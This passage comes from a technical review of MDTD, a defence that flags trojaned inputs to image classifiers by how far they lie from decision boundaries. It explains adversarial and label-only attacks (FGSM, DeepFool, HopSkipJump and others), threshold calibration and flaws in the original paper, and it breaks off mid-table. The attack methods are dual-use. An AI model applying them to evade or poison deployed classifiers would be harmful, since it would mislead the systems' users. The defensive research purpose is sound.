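Recomputing the gradient lets the path bend towards a boundary that a straight line from x would miss or meet later. On a neural network, this usually gives a smaller reading than FGSM, and so a tighter upper bound. It does not help on the linear example, where the gradient is the same everywhere. The reading also depends on the step size. For the same input and model, the class changes after seven steps with ε = 0.15, giving a reading of 2.1, and after four steps with ε = 0.3, giving a reading of 2.4.

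Smaller steps reduce this overshoot but require more computation, since each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Rajabi and colleagues do not report the step size or the maximum number of steps they used to measure distances, so someone rebuilding MDTD from the paper could measure different distances with the same model.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and IFGSM look for a change that works and use its size as the distance. Minimum-norm attacks aim for the smallest change directly.

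DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear near the input. For every rival class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's by the size of that gap's gradient. It then moves the input straight to the boundary with the smallest estimated distance, and repeats the calculation from there if the class has not changed. On the linear example, DeepFool subtracts (1.45, 0.73, 0.36, 0.36) from the input and reaches the boundary in one step, at the correct distance of 1.71. On a curved boundary, the linear estimate is wrong, and DeepFool stops at the first crossing without checking for a nearer one.

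Estimating the distance to each rival class's boundary separately could matter for trojaned inputs. Suppose a model classifies a trojaned bird as a frog. The logit for "cat" is 3 below the logit for "frog", and the gradient of this gap has size 3, so the estimated distance to that boundary is 1. The logit for "bird" is 5 below, but the gradient of its gap has size 10, so its boundary is only an estimated 0.5 away. FGSM with the usual cross-entropy loss weights each rival in proportion to the model's probability for it. "Cat" has about 7.4 times the probability of "bird", so FGSM mostly moves the input toward the more distant boundary. Triggers tend to create steep gradients, which makes this situation likely.

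Scionis and colleagues deal with this by running some attacks separately towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They accept any change of class along the way, since the target only guides the search.

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change to the input and the predicted class's remaining lead over the other classes. If the weight on the lead is too low, the predicted class stays the same, and if it is too high, the change to the input is larger than necessary. The user has to repeat the search with different weights, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) identifies this tuning as the reason the attack needs so many passes.

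Newer attacks replace the weight with a radius that changes during the search. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) searches for a change of class at a given L2 radius, then shrinks the radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) extends the idea to other norms. If the radius in the linear example started at 1 and grew by 5% after every failure, the search would first succeed after 11 increases, at a radius of 1.71. Further rounds would test slightly smaller radii. In a neural network, the best direction changes during the search, so the attack adjusts direction and radius together.

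Asokraj suggests that the traffic sign and house number datasets may need a method that takes more computation, such as Carlini–Wagner, because the certified radii of clean and trojaned images were closer together on them.

### Measuring distance from labels alone

With label-only access there is no gradient to follow, but Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to recover a direction from predicted classes alone. Starting from an input x, the procedure has five steps:

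1. Find any point that the model assigns to a different class. *Back in Black* (2021) describes adding random noise to x until the class changes.
2. Search back towards x. Test the midpoint between x and the other point, keep the half in which the class changes, and repeat until the point lies almost on the boundary. Ten tests narrow the gap by a factor of about 1,000.
3. Estimate which way leads deeper into the other class. Draw B random directions u, each of length 1, move a tiny distance from the boundary point along each, and record φ = +1 if the class differs from that of x and −1 if it does not. The average of φ·u approximates the direction at right angles to the boundary.
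4. Take a step in that direction, trying shorter steps if the first lands back in the original class.
5. Search back towards x again, and repeat from step 3.

In the linear example, suppose the starting point comes from lowering the first value by 4. The search back ends with that value lowered by 2, so the first reading is 2. If the direction estimate is perfect and each step has length 1, the next two readings are 1.83 and 1.76. The point moves along the boundary towards the place nearest to x, where the distance is 1.71.

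Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method, for two classes and with access to the true gradient, converges to a point where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary, unlike a flat one, can have several such points, so the method may stop at one that is not the nearest.

Trojaned inputs tend to keep their class under noise, so using random noise to find the attack's starting point could take a lot of noise or fail. The user already has clean images and can instead start from any that the model assigns to a different class.

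The expensive part is step 3. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the user wants, so each answer carries very little information. For a flat boundary in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the correct direction is roughly

1 / √(1 + πn / 2B)

The cosine is about 0.14 with 100 random directions and 0.41 with 1,000, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. With white-box access, a single backward pass gives the local direction.

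If each round uses 100 random directions and 20 further queries for the two searches, forty rounds take 4,800 queries for one input. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate, measuring one input would take 2.7 minutes, and measuring 500 clean images, the number in the MDTD image experiments, would take about 22 hours. Chen and colleagues also point out that a service may treat a burst of nearly identical queries as fraud, so the provider might block a user who is only screening inputs.

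HopSkipJump is no longer the obvious choice among label-only attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared these attacks at different query budgets, and CISA stood out because of how it adapts its sampling and step size.

Label-only membership inference used the same measurement before MDTD, and Asokraj cites it as a precedent. In this attack, an attacker estimates an input's distance from a decision boundary to guess whether the input was in the model's training data. This works because models tend to place their training examples farther from a boundary than new inputs, so an unusually large distance can have causes other than a trojan.

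### Which label the attack should start from

In the formula from Rajabi and colleagues, y is the input's true label. A new input's true label is unknown, so the attack has to start from the class the model predicts.

Using the true label would defeat the detector. An adversarial attack normally counts as successful once the model's prediction differs from the true label. A trojaned image of a bird that the model classifies as a frog already meets this condition before the attack adds any noise, so its measured distance would be zero. Trojaned inputs would then have the smallest distances instead of the largest.

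Clean inputs have a milder form of the same problem. The Flower102 model without a trojan classified only 50.59% of clean images correctly, so about half would have a distance of zero if measured from their true labels. If the user measured clean images from their true labels and incoming images from their predicted labels, the distances would not be comparable, and far too many incoming images would appear far from the decision boundary.

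For graphs, Rajabi and colleagues state the condition in terms of the predicted class, and the analyses of HopSkipJump and minimum-norm attacks also use the predicted class. But attack libraries usually require a label and let the user choose it, so anyone building a detector with one should always pass in the model's own prediction.

### When the search fails

An attack that fails to change the input's class gives no distance. The input might be far from every boundary, or the attack might have moved in a bad direction, reached the limits of the pixel range or run out of steps. If the software records the result as infinity, or as the largest value it tried, the detector flags the input in all these cases.

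Attacks fail often enough to affect a detector's false positive rate. Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on five CIFAR10 models and counted how often each attack found a change that worked, however large. FGSM succeeded on 97.6% of images, and an L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 86.2%. If a detector treated failure as a large distance and its attack failed on 2.4% of clean inputs, it would flag those inputs at any threshold. One of the five models was built to obscure its gradients, so attacks may fail less often on an ordinary model.

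A failed attack can also inflate the detector's score. Asokraj explains that MDTD scored perfectly on COLLAB, a set of collaboration graphs, because neither attack could change the class of the trojaned graphs. Those graphs may have been far from a boundary, but the score alone cannot establish that.

A common cause of attack failure is gradient masking, in which small changes to the input could alter the prediction but the gradient does not lead to them. Rounding pixel values during preprocessing is enough to cause it, because the output then changes only when a pixel value crosses a rounding threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though the boundary may be close.

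High confidence can have the same effect. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. This factor is about 0.047 for a margin of 3 and 0.000006 for a margin of 12. FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so small values work as long as their signs are right. But once the margin exceeds about 90, the factor is below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic and may round to zero. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten would turn a margin of 12 into one of 120 without moving any boundary, and FGSM would then have no direction to follow at any step size.

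This matters for trojan detection because models tend to classify trojaned inputs more confidently than clean ones. Masking could therefore make the attack fail mainly on trojaned inputs, and the detector would perform well without having measured distance. It might then fail with a better attack.

A loss based on the difference between two scores avoids the problem, because its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. The choice of loss can have a large effect. Cinà and colleagues compared two implementations of the APGD attack in L2 on models that classify large photographs. The implementation with a score-difference loss scored 95.9% on their measure of accuracy, and the one with cross-entropy scored 36.2%. They listed the loss as one difference between the implementations but did not isolate its effect.

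A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump is a useful check on a gradient-based attack such as IFGSM, since it does not rely on the model's gradients. If HopSkipJump finds a smaller change than IFGSM does, the IFGSM estimate was too high. Both estimates are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, so the user can keep the smaller one.

Researchers who build their own trojaned models can also check the estimated distance against the size of the trigger, because a trojaned image's distance from the boundary cannot exceed the size of its trigger. A white patch of four by four pixels on a black background has an L2 size of 6.9, the same as an FGSM perturbation with a step of 0.125. If FGSM needs a larger step for an image with this trigger, its estimate of the L2 distance is certainly too high.

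Even when an attack succeeds, its distance estimate depends on its settings. A larger budget can lower the estimate but cannot raise it, provided the software keeps the smallest successful change found so far. Cinà and colleagues cite *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), which showed that some implementations return the last change tried, even if an earlier one was smaller. Attacks with random starting points can also give different estimates for the same input on each run, enough to change the verdict for an input near the threshold. Clean and incoming inputs therefore have to be measured with the same attack, settings and budget.

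### What accurate measurement costs

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. For each image, they took the smallest change that any attack had found as the standard, then scored every attack by how closely its results matched that standard over the full range of change sizes. They call this score optimality, and 100% means that no other attack found a smaller change on any image. The table gives averages over the five CIFAR10 models.

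| Attack | Norm | Optimality | Images on which it found a change | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 62.9% | 97.6% | 40 / 20 |
| Fast gradient method (FGSM without the sign) | L2 | 37.9% | 97.6% | 41 / 20 |
| BIM | L-infinity | 94.6% | 99.9% | 999 / 989 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 40.6% | 98.6% | 256 / 255 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L-infinity | 62.5% | 86.2% | 1,321 / 640 |
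| FMN | L2 | 90.8% | 99.5% | 998 / 998 |
| DDN | L2 | 92.9% | 100% | 998 / 998 |

BIM's good benchmark result does not apply directly to MDTD. In the benchmark, BIM ran repeatedly with different size limits to search for the smallest one at which it succeeded. The version in Asokraj's thesis runs once and stops as soon as the predicted class changes.

Library code is another source of error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) reports that APGD's optimality on CIFAR10 was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The weaker version used five random starts instead of one and exhausted its budget before it could try smaller changes. The paper lists DDN, PDPGD and APGD among the most consistently accurate attacks, and notes that PDPGD needs less computation than APGD.

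A combination of attacks is even more accurate. Scionis and colleagues selected several minimum-norm attacks, divided a fixed number of passes among them and kept the smallest change that any of them found. On 13 models they had not used for the selection, the average L2 optimality was 98.8% with 4,000 passes per image and only slightly higher, 99.6%, with 12,000. All the attacks in the combination rely on gradients, so the results are unreliable for a model with masked gradients. Neither benchmark included a trojaned model.

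Rajabi and colleagues say MDTD takes little computation but give no timings. We can estimate them from the work of Cinà and colleagues, who also timed five leading L-infinity attacks on one CIFAR10 image at a time, as a detector might have to run them. Each run took 8.8 to 12.4 seconds on a V100, a graphics processor from 2017, or roughly 140 to 200 passes a second. At that speed, the 60 passes of an FGSM search would take less than half a second, the 4,000-pass combination 20 to 30 seconds, and the 12,000-pass one 60 to 90 seconds. Newer hardware would be faster, but the prediction that the detector is protecting needs only one forward pass.

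The user can avoid much of this computation, because more searching can only lower the estimated distance. Scionis and colleagues therefore reject a weak model after 4,000 passes, without running the other 8,000. A detector that raises an alarm only for large distances could likewise stop searching and pass an input as soon as any attack finds a change smaller than the threshold. A fast attack would clear many clean inputs in a fraction of a second, and slower attacks would run only on inputs that still looked distant.

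## Setting the alarm threshold from clean inputs

To set the alarm threshold, the user measures the distance to the decision boundary for a calibration set of clean inputs on the same model, then picks a distance that few of them exceed. Rajabi and colleagues choose the threshold by fitting a normal distribution to these distances. Their formula for large calibration sets is standard, but their formula for small sets produces far too many false alarms, and their theorem on the worst-case false positive rate appears to have a sign error. A threshold based on ranks needs fewer assumptions and has a valid guarantee.

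### Fitting a normal distribution

Let μ be the mean of the calibration distances and σ their standard deviation. In MDTD, an input x with measured distance d(x) raises an alarm if

|d(x) − μ| > ασ

Rajabi and colleagues took this rule from Walter Shewhart's 1931 book on quality control in manufacturing. For the image tests, they estimated μ and σ from 500 clean images.

The multiplier α depends on γ, the false positive rate the user will tolerate. If clean distances follow a normal distribution, the share lying more than α standard deviations from the mean is 2Q(α), where Q is the area under the upper tail of the standard normal curve. Setting that share equal to γ gives

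α = √2 · erfc⁻¹(γ)

where erfc⁻¹ is the inverse of the complementary error function, another way of writing the normal tail. A tolerated rate of 5% gives α = 1.96, and 15% gives 1.44. If clean distances have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 5% rule flags anything above 1.19 or below 0.01.

Rajabi and colleagues use α for both the multiplier and the tolerated false-alarm rate, which could mislead anyone implementing the method from their paper. They report a "threshold of α = 0.15" for their tests on graphs. They must mean the rate, because a multiplier of 0.15 would flag 88% of clean inputs. They also write that a larger α produces more false alarms, which is true only of the rate.

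### The formula for small calibration sets

For calibration sets of 30 inputs or fewer, Rajabi and colleagues switch to

α = T · μ / (σ√N)

N is the number of calibration inputs, and T is a critical value of Student's t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating σ from little data.

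The formula resembles a confidence interval for a mean, which extends Tσ/√N to either side. That interval shows where the true mean probably lies, and it narrows as N grows. A detector needs the range in which a single new distance will probably fall, and more data can't make that range narrower than the spread of the distances themselves. The formula also uses μ where the confidence interval uses σ, and Rajabi and colleagues don't explain why.

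Take 20 clean inputs with a mean distance of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a target of 5%. T is 2.093, so

α = 2.093 × 0.6 / (0.3 × √20) = 0.94

Under a normal distribution, roughly 35% of clean inputs lie more than 0.94 standard deviations from the mean, seven times the target.

The usual tool for this job is a prediction interval. A new distance varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the estimated mean has a variance of σ²/N. The difference between them therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/N), and the multiplier is

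α = T · √(1 + 1/N) = 2.093 × √1.05 = 2.14

This multiplier is slightly above 1.96, as it should be with so little data, and it approaches 1.96 as N grows. The multiplier in the MDTD formula moves away from 1.96 instead. With the same mean and standard deviation, it is 0.75 for 30 inputs, and adding a thirty-first switches the user to the other formula, where the multiplier is 1.96.

This mistake doesn't affect the published results, because every test used at least 100 clean inputs. It would affect someone who followed the paper with a small clean set.

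### The theorem on false positives

Rajabi and colleagues also offer an upper bound on the chance that a clean input x raises an alarm:

P(alarm) ≤ exp(−(ζ + ασ)² / 2σ²)

ζ limits how much x's distance from the decision boundary can differ from that of x̂, the most similar calibration input of the same class. It grows as the two inputs become less alike and as the model's gradient becomes less stable, so a larger ζ means that the calibration set provides less information about x. Yet in this formula, a larger ζ lowers the bound on false alarms, although having less information about x should not make false alarms less likely.

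The problem arises in one step of the proof. An alarm on the upper side requires d(x) ≥ μ + ασ. Since d(x) is at most d(x̂) + ζ, this can happen only if

d(x̂) ≥ μ + ασ − ζ

The published proof puts d(x̂) − ζ in place of d(x). That is the smallest value d(x) could have, whereas an upper bound on the chance of an alarm needs the largest. With the sign corrected, the standard tail bound for a normal distribution gives

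P(alarm) ≤ exp(−(ασ − ζ)² / 2σ²)

as long as ζ is smaller than ασ. Beyond that point the argument gives no bound at all. The table compares the two versions for α = 1.96.

| Uncertainty ζ | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 0.5σ | 4.9% | 34% |
| σ | 1.3% | 63% |
| 2σ | 0.04% | 100% |

The published bound is also inconsistent with the rule it describes. With a multiplier of 1.96, 5% of normally distributed clean inputs raise an alarm, so the worst case cannot be 1.3%. Asokraj gives an earlier version with an extra factor of 2, which accounts for alarms on both sides but keeps the plus sign.

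Even the corrected bound would be of little use. The proof treats d(x̂) as a random draw from the normal distribution, although x̂ was selected for its similarity to x. It also assumes that the distances are solutions to the optimisation problem with the weight λ, but the attacks in MDTD don't solve that problem.

### Alarms on one side or both

As written, the MDTD rule flags inputs that are unusually close to a boundary as well as those unusually far from one, but the premise supports flagging only the far ones. Rajabi and colleagues are inconsistent about this, since they elsewhere describe flagging inputs "beyond" a threshold distance, and their proof covers only the upper tail.

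A one-sided rule puts all the allowed false alarms on the upper side, where trojaned inputs are expected. The multiplier for a 5% target drops from 1.96 to 1.64, and in the example with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, the upper threshold drops from 1.19 to 1.09. A trojaned input at 1.15 then raises an alarm, with no increase in the false alarm rate. The lower side may still be worth watching, because ordinary adversarial examples tend to lie just across a boundary, and an attacker might train the model to put trojaned inputs there too. A user who wants both alarms can set the two thresholds separately, for instance with 4% of clean inputs above the upper one and 1% below the lower one.

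To set STRIP's threshold, Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the entropy scores of clean inputs and chose a false positive rate. They then flagged inputs that scored below the matching percentile. For one model of handwritten digits, a rate of 0.05% put the threshold below zero. Entropy is never negative, so the detector could not have flagged anything.

Boundary distances cannot be negative, and they are probably skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. Rajabi and colleagues don't show the distribution of their measured distances, but the certified radii of clean inputs have a standard deviation larger than their mean on all five image datasets. A normal distribution with such a large standard deviation would give at least 16% of clean inputs a negative radius.

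The share of clean inputs flagged can be higher or lower than the target. Suppose clean distances follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The two-sided MDTD rule would then flag 8.7% of clean inputs when the target is 15%, 5.2% when it is 5%, and 2.8% when it is 1%. A user who checked the fit only at 5% would miss the errors at the other two targets.

### Ranking a new input among clean ones

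The user can avoid assuming any particular shape by counting how many calibration inputs lie at least as far from a boundary as the new one. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration distances ≥ d(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p(x) ≤ γ. With 500 calibration inputs and a 5% target, it flags any input whose distance is larger than the 25th largest in the calibration set.

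If the new input is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 inputs. The chance that it is among the top 25 of 501 is therefore 25/501, or 4.99%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states more generally that the false alarm probability is at most γ for any distribution of the scores. The added 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. Without it, an input farther out than all 20 members of a small calibration set would get a p-value of zero, even though about one in 21 clean inputs lands that far out.

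The rule also sets a minimum number of calibration inputs. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% false-alarm target needs at least 19 inputs, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999. With fewer, the detector can never raise an alarm. Fitting a normal distribution still gives a threshold with fewer inputs, but it relies on an assumption about the tail, where the user has no data.

Failed attacks also do less harm to a threshold set by ranking than to a fitted one. If the software records one failure as an infinite distance, the mean becomes infinite and the fitted threshold is useless, whereas in a ranking the failure is one more large value. But if the attack fails on more clean inputs than the target false-alarm rate allows, the threshold set by ranking also becomes infinite, and the user needs a better attack.

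FGSM with a fixed increment gives many inputs the same distance. The formula counts ties against an alarm, which keeps the guarantee but may push the actual false positive rate well below the target. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) suggests breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores, which are here the calibration distances and the new input's distance.

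The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but a user has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the false positive rate varies between calibration sets. If scores are continuous, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)γ rounded down. With 500 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the rate lies between about 3.5% and 6.7% for 90% of calibration sets. With 20 inputs and the same target, there is a 12% chance that it exceeds 10%.

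A user who wants more certainty about the false-alarm rate can raise the threshold. With 500 calibration inputs, using the 19th largest distance instead of the 25th gives at least 90% confidence that the rate is no more than 5%, but the detector will miss a few more trojaned inputs.

Users should also be careful about combining p-values from different inputs, because they all depend on the same calibration set. For example, a user might pool a day's p-values with Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether anything in a batch is abnormal. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of about 20.5%.

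### Which clean inputs to calibrate on

Rajabi and colleagues drew their 500 images at random from the training set, although they note that the clean inputs can come from elsewhere. Training images may bias the threshold because they tend to lie farther from a decision boundary than new inputs do.

The size of the bias varies a lot. In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020), HopSkipJump gave an average L2 distance of 1.0755 for training images and 0.1102 for unseen ones on one CIFAR10 model. A threshold set from those training images would be far too high for new images, so the detector would raise hardly any false alarms but miss many trojaned inputs. The certified radii in the same study differ less: for training and unseen images respectively, they were 0.1814 and 0.0909 on one CIFAR10 model, and 0.1036 and 0.1032 on another. *Membership inference attack with relative decision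 boundary distance* (2023) reports that among correctly classified inputs, training examples are on average not much farther from the boundary than unseen ones. The bias is probably small for a model that generalises well, but the user can avoid it entirely by calibrating on inputs the model has never seen.

The calibration set should include clean inputs that the model misclassifies, in the same proportion as the detector will receive them, because the user cannot tell which incoming inputs are misclassified. Their distances should be measured from the predicted class, as for every other input. Studies of boundary distance often set misclassified inputs aside instead. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), for example, gives each one a distance of zero.

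Discarding misclassified inputs matters most when the model is inaccurate. Suppose the model misclassifies half of all clean inputs, as on Flower102, and that these all lie close to a boundary. If the threshold is set so that 5% of the correctly classified inputs exceed it, only 2.5% of all clean inputs will. The detector then raises half as many false alarms as the user agreed to tolerate, and misses trojaned inputs that a lower threshold would have caught. Rajabi and colleagues assume a labelled clean set, but the user doesn't need labels if misclassified inputs are kept and distance is measured from the predicted class.

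A few trojaned inputs in the calibration set raise a threshold from a fitted normal distribution more than one from a ranking. Suppose clean distances are normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, and ten of the 500 calibration inputs are trojaned, all at a distance of 3. The one-sided fitted threshold rises from 1.09 to 1.39, because the ten large values increase both the mean and the standard deviation. The ranked threshold rises only to about 1.16. If 25 were trojaned, however, the ranked threshold would rise to 3, the distance of the trojaned inputs, and the detector would miss any trojaned input at that distance or closer.

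### A threshold for each predicted class

Some classes lie farther from the decision boundaries than others. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) compared the share of each class lying beyond a given distance, and found that on several image datasets the share for some classes was very different from the rest. They also grouped photographs of faces by age, gender and race. On models that estimate a person's age, faces in the 0–15 class were farther from a boundary than average in every model tested, and faces of Black people were closer.

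A single threshold would produce most of its false alarms in classes whose clean inputs lie far from the decision boundary. For example, if two equally common classes have clean distances averaging 0.4 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, a threshold of 0.99 gives 5% false alarms overall. The rate is 10% in the farther class and almost zero in the closer one. The threshold also misses a trojaned input at distance 0.9 that the model assigns to the closer class, even though that distance is more than three standard deviations above the class's clean average.

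Setting a separate threshold for each class solves both problems. The user groups the calibration inputs by predicted class, because the true class of a new input is unknown. Each new input is then ranked only among the calibration inputs with the same prediction. For the close class, the threshold drops to 0.65. Trojaned inputs are all classified as the attacker's target class, so only that class's threshold affects their detection, but the user doesn't know which class it is and has to set a threshold for every class.

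Setting a separate threshold for each class takes much more data. With a 5% target, every class needs at least 19 calibration inputs. If the predictions are evenly spread, 500 images provide 50 for each class of CIFAR10, about 12 for each of the 43 classes of traffic signs and only five for each class of CIFAR100. Even with 50 inputs, the false positive rate is uncertain. The threshold is then the second largest distance, and the rate averages 3.9% with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A user with too few images can pool classes that have similar distances, but should choose the groups using other clean inputs, because grouping and calibrating on the same inputs would undermine the guarantee on the false positive rate.

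Separate thresholds for each class could also help the attacker. If the trojan enlarges the target class's region, clean inputs in that class may lie unusually far from a boundary. The threshold would then be highest for the class that the model assigns to trojaned inputs.

### Changes in the inputs or the model

Every threshold discussed here depends on clean inputs in use resembling the calibration inputs. If a camera is replaced or the weather changes, the distances may change. In the example with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, if new clean inputs lie 0.15 farther from the boundary, the false positive rate of the one-sided 5% rule rises to 12.6%. If they lie 0.15 closer, it falls to 1.6%, but trojaned inputs may also have moved below the threshold.

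A change in the share of inputs that raise an alarm is worth investigating, but it could result from either an attack or a change in the clean inputs. The detector should not recalibrate itself on incoming traffic, because an attacker could then send enough trojaned inputs to raise the threshold.

A model update moves the boundaries, so the old distances no longer apply. Nanda and colleagues found that some groups of inputs were farther from a boundary than average in one model and closer than average in another model for the same task. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that if an attacker retrains the model, the user could measure clean inputs again and recompute the threshold. The same procedure suits an ordinary update by the provider. In either case, the user has to keep the clean inputs, not just their distances, and the new model must not be trained on them.

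Measuring 500 images again takes a few minutes with FGSM but could take most of a day with HopSkipJump and label-only access. Because a provider may update a model without announcing it, a user with label-only access can measure a handful of fixed inputs every day and recalibrate fully when their distances change. A new attack library, step size or image-resizing method also calls for recalibration, since each can change the measured distances of the same inputs.

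### A worked calibration

Suppose a user tolerates 5% false alarms and has 20 clean photographs that the model has never seen. The user runs the same IFGSM attack on each, starting from the predicted class, and records the L2 size of the change at which the prediction switches. In order, the distances are:

0.20, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.35, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.59, 0.63, 0.67, 0.72, 0.78, 0.85, 0.95, 1.08, 1.40

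The distances have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The median is 0.545, and the largest distance is much farther from it than the smallest, so the distribution is skewed. The table shows the effect of each rule.

| Rule | Distances flagged | Calibration inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MDTD formula for small sets | below 0.32 or above 0.88 | 6 of 20 |
| Two-sided prediction interval | above 1.24 | 1 of 20 |
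| One-sided prediction interval | above 1.13 | 1 of 20 |
| Ranking | above 1.40 | 0 of 20 |

Three new photographs have distances of 0.98, 1.30 and 1.62. Two calibration distances are at least 0.98, so the first photograph's p-value is 3/21, or 0.14. The photographs at 1.30 and 1.62 have p-values of 0.095 and 0.048. The ranking flags only the photograph at 1.62, while the prediction intervals also flag the one at 1.30. The MDTD formula flags all three.

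The photograph at 1.30 is too close to the threshold to judge from 20 clean inputs. The user collects another 480 clean photographs, measures them the same way and finds that the 25th largest of the 500 distances is 1.22. This becomes the new threshold, so the photograph at 1.30 now raises an alarm.

Before relying on the threshold, the user measures 200 clean photographs that were not used to set it. About 10 should raise an alarm. If 20 or more do, chance is unlikely to be the cause, and the user should check whether the two sets of photographs differ or whether the attack ran differently on them.

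## Measuring detection on images against other detectors

In the image tests by Rajabi and colleagues, at least one version of MDTD scored higher than all four rival detectors in 20 of 30 combinations of dataset and trigger. But its false positive rates were often around 15%, and in four measurements it flagged trojaned images less often than clean ones. Newer detectors do well on some of the same triggers, but nobody appears to have tested them alongside MDTD.

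### The rivals and the score

MDTD ran in three versions, one for each way of estimating distance: FGSM, IFGSM and HopSkipJump. WideResNets, a large type of image network, classified the images in CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Flower102. A small network with four convolutional layers classified traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN).

Two of the four rivals are serious competitors: STRIP, in the version that makes 20 mixtures of each input, and a frequency-based detector. The frequency-based detector uses the discrete cosine transform to split an image into coarse and fine patterns, then detects the unusual mix of them that a pasted or blended trigger tends to leave. It uses only the image, not the model, so its false positive rate on a given dataset is the same for all six triggers. Rajabi and colleagues trained it on the full training set, which an MDTD user would not have.

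The other two detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, are designed to filter training sets. Both use internal features to sort a large batch of examples into clean and suspicious groups. They did badly here, so outperforming them is little evidence that MDTD works well. On CIFAR100 with the white square, spectral signatures flagged 75.7% of trojaned images and 74.3% of clean ones. On most datasets its two rates add up to 150%, as they would if it always discarded three quarters of a batch that was half trojaned and half clean.

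The score for comparing the detectors is called F1, but it isn't the usual F1. Rajabi and colleagues define it as

F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of trojaned inputs that raise an alarm. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean inputs that raise no alarm, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The usual F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Unlike TNR, precision depends on how common trojaned inputs are.

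MDTD's scores can't be compared with F1 scores from other papers, because its formula and the usual F1 can give very different results. IFGSM caught 95.4% of CIFAR10 images with the near-invisible trigger, at a false positive rate of 13.8%. For those rates, the MDTD formula gives 0.91. The usual F1 is also 0.91 if half the inputs are trojaned, but 0.014 if one in 1,000 is. A detector that flags everything scores 0 on the MDTD formula, but 0.67 on the usual F1 when half the inputs are trojaned.

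### How often MDTD won

The scores in the table are averages over the six triggers. The last column gives the number of triggers for which the best of the three MDTD versions scored higher than every other detector.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a trojan | FGSM | IFGSM | HopSkipJump | STRIP | Frequency | MDTD wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 55.69% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 6 of 6 |
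| CIFAR10 | 82.57% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 6 of 6 |
| GTSRB | 88.57% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 3 of 6 |
| SVHN | 89.63% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0 of 6 |
| Flower102 | 50.59% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0 | 5 of 6 |

MDTD has the highest score in 20 of 30 cases, so Rajabi and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it does "in almost all cases". The frequency-based detector scored highest in nine of the other ten, including all six on house numbers, and STRIP scored highest on the near-invisible trigger on flowers.

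Taking the best of three versions also makes MDTD look better than it would in use, because a user has to choose one before knowing the trigger. FGSM alone beats all four other detectors in 17 cases, IFGSM in 17 with one tie, and HopSkipJump in 15. Four of the 20 wins are by 0.02 or less, which is within sampling error. All of MDTD's false positive rates are multiples of 0.2%, so they probably come from 500 clean images. With that many images, a measured rate of 15% could easily be off by three percentage points.

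The published scores for the two training-set filters do not match their published rates. With the coffee mug on flowers, activation clustering flagged every trojaned image and 19.2% of clean ones. Those rates give a score of 0.89, but the published score is 0.456. Recalculating the scores leaves the total at 20, although FGSM would narrowly lose the coffee mug case.

The frequency-based detector was nearly perfect on house numbers, flagging only 0.2% of clean images, but it was useless on flowers because it flagged every clean image. Rajabi and colleagues attribute this difference to how many frequencies the clean images contain. A user with some clean images could discover the failure on flowers in minutes, before relying on the detector. That makes it less dangerous than a low true positive rate, which the user can't measure without trojaned examples.

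### The rates behind the scores

Each cell in the next table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, in per cent.

| Dataset and trigger | FGSM | IFGSM | HopSkipJump | STRIP | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, coffee mug | 100 / 3.6 | 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 3.0 | 100 / 8.7 | 99.6 / 11.6 |
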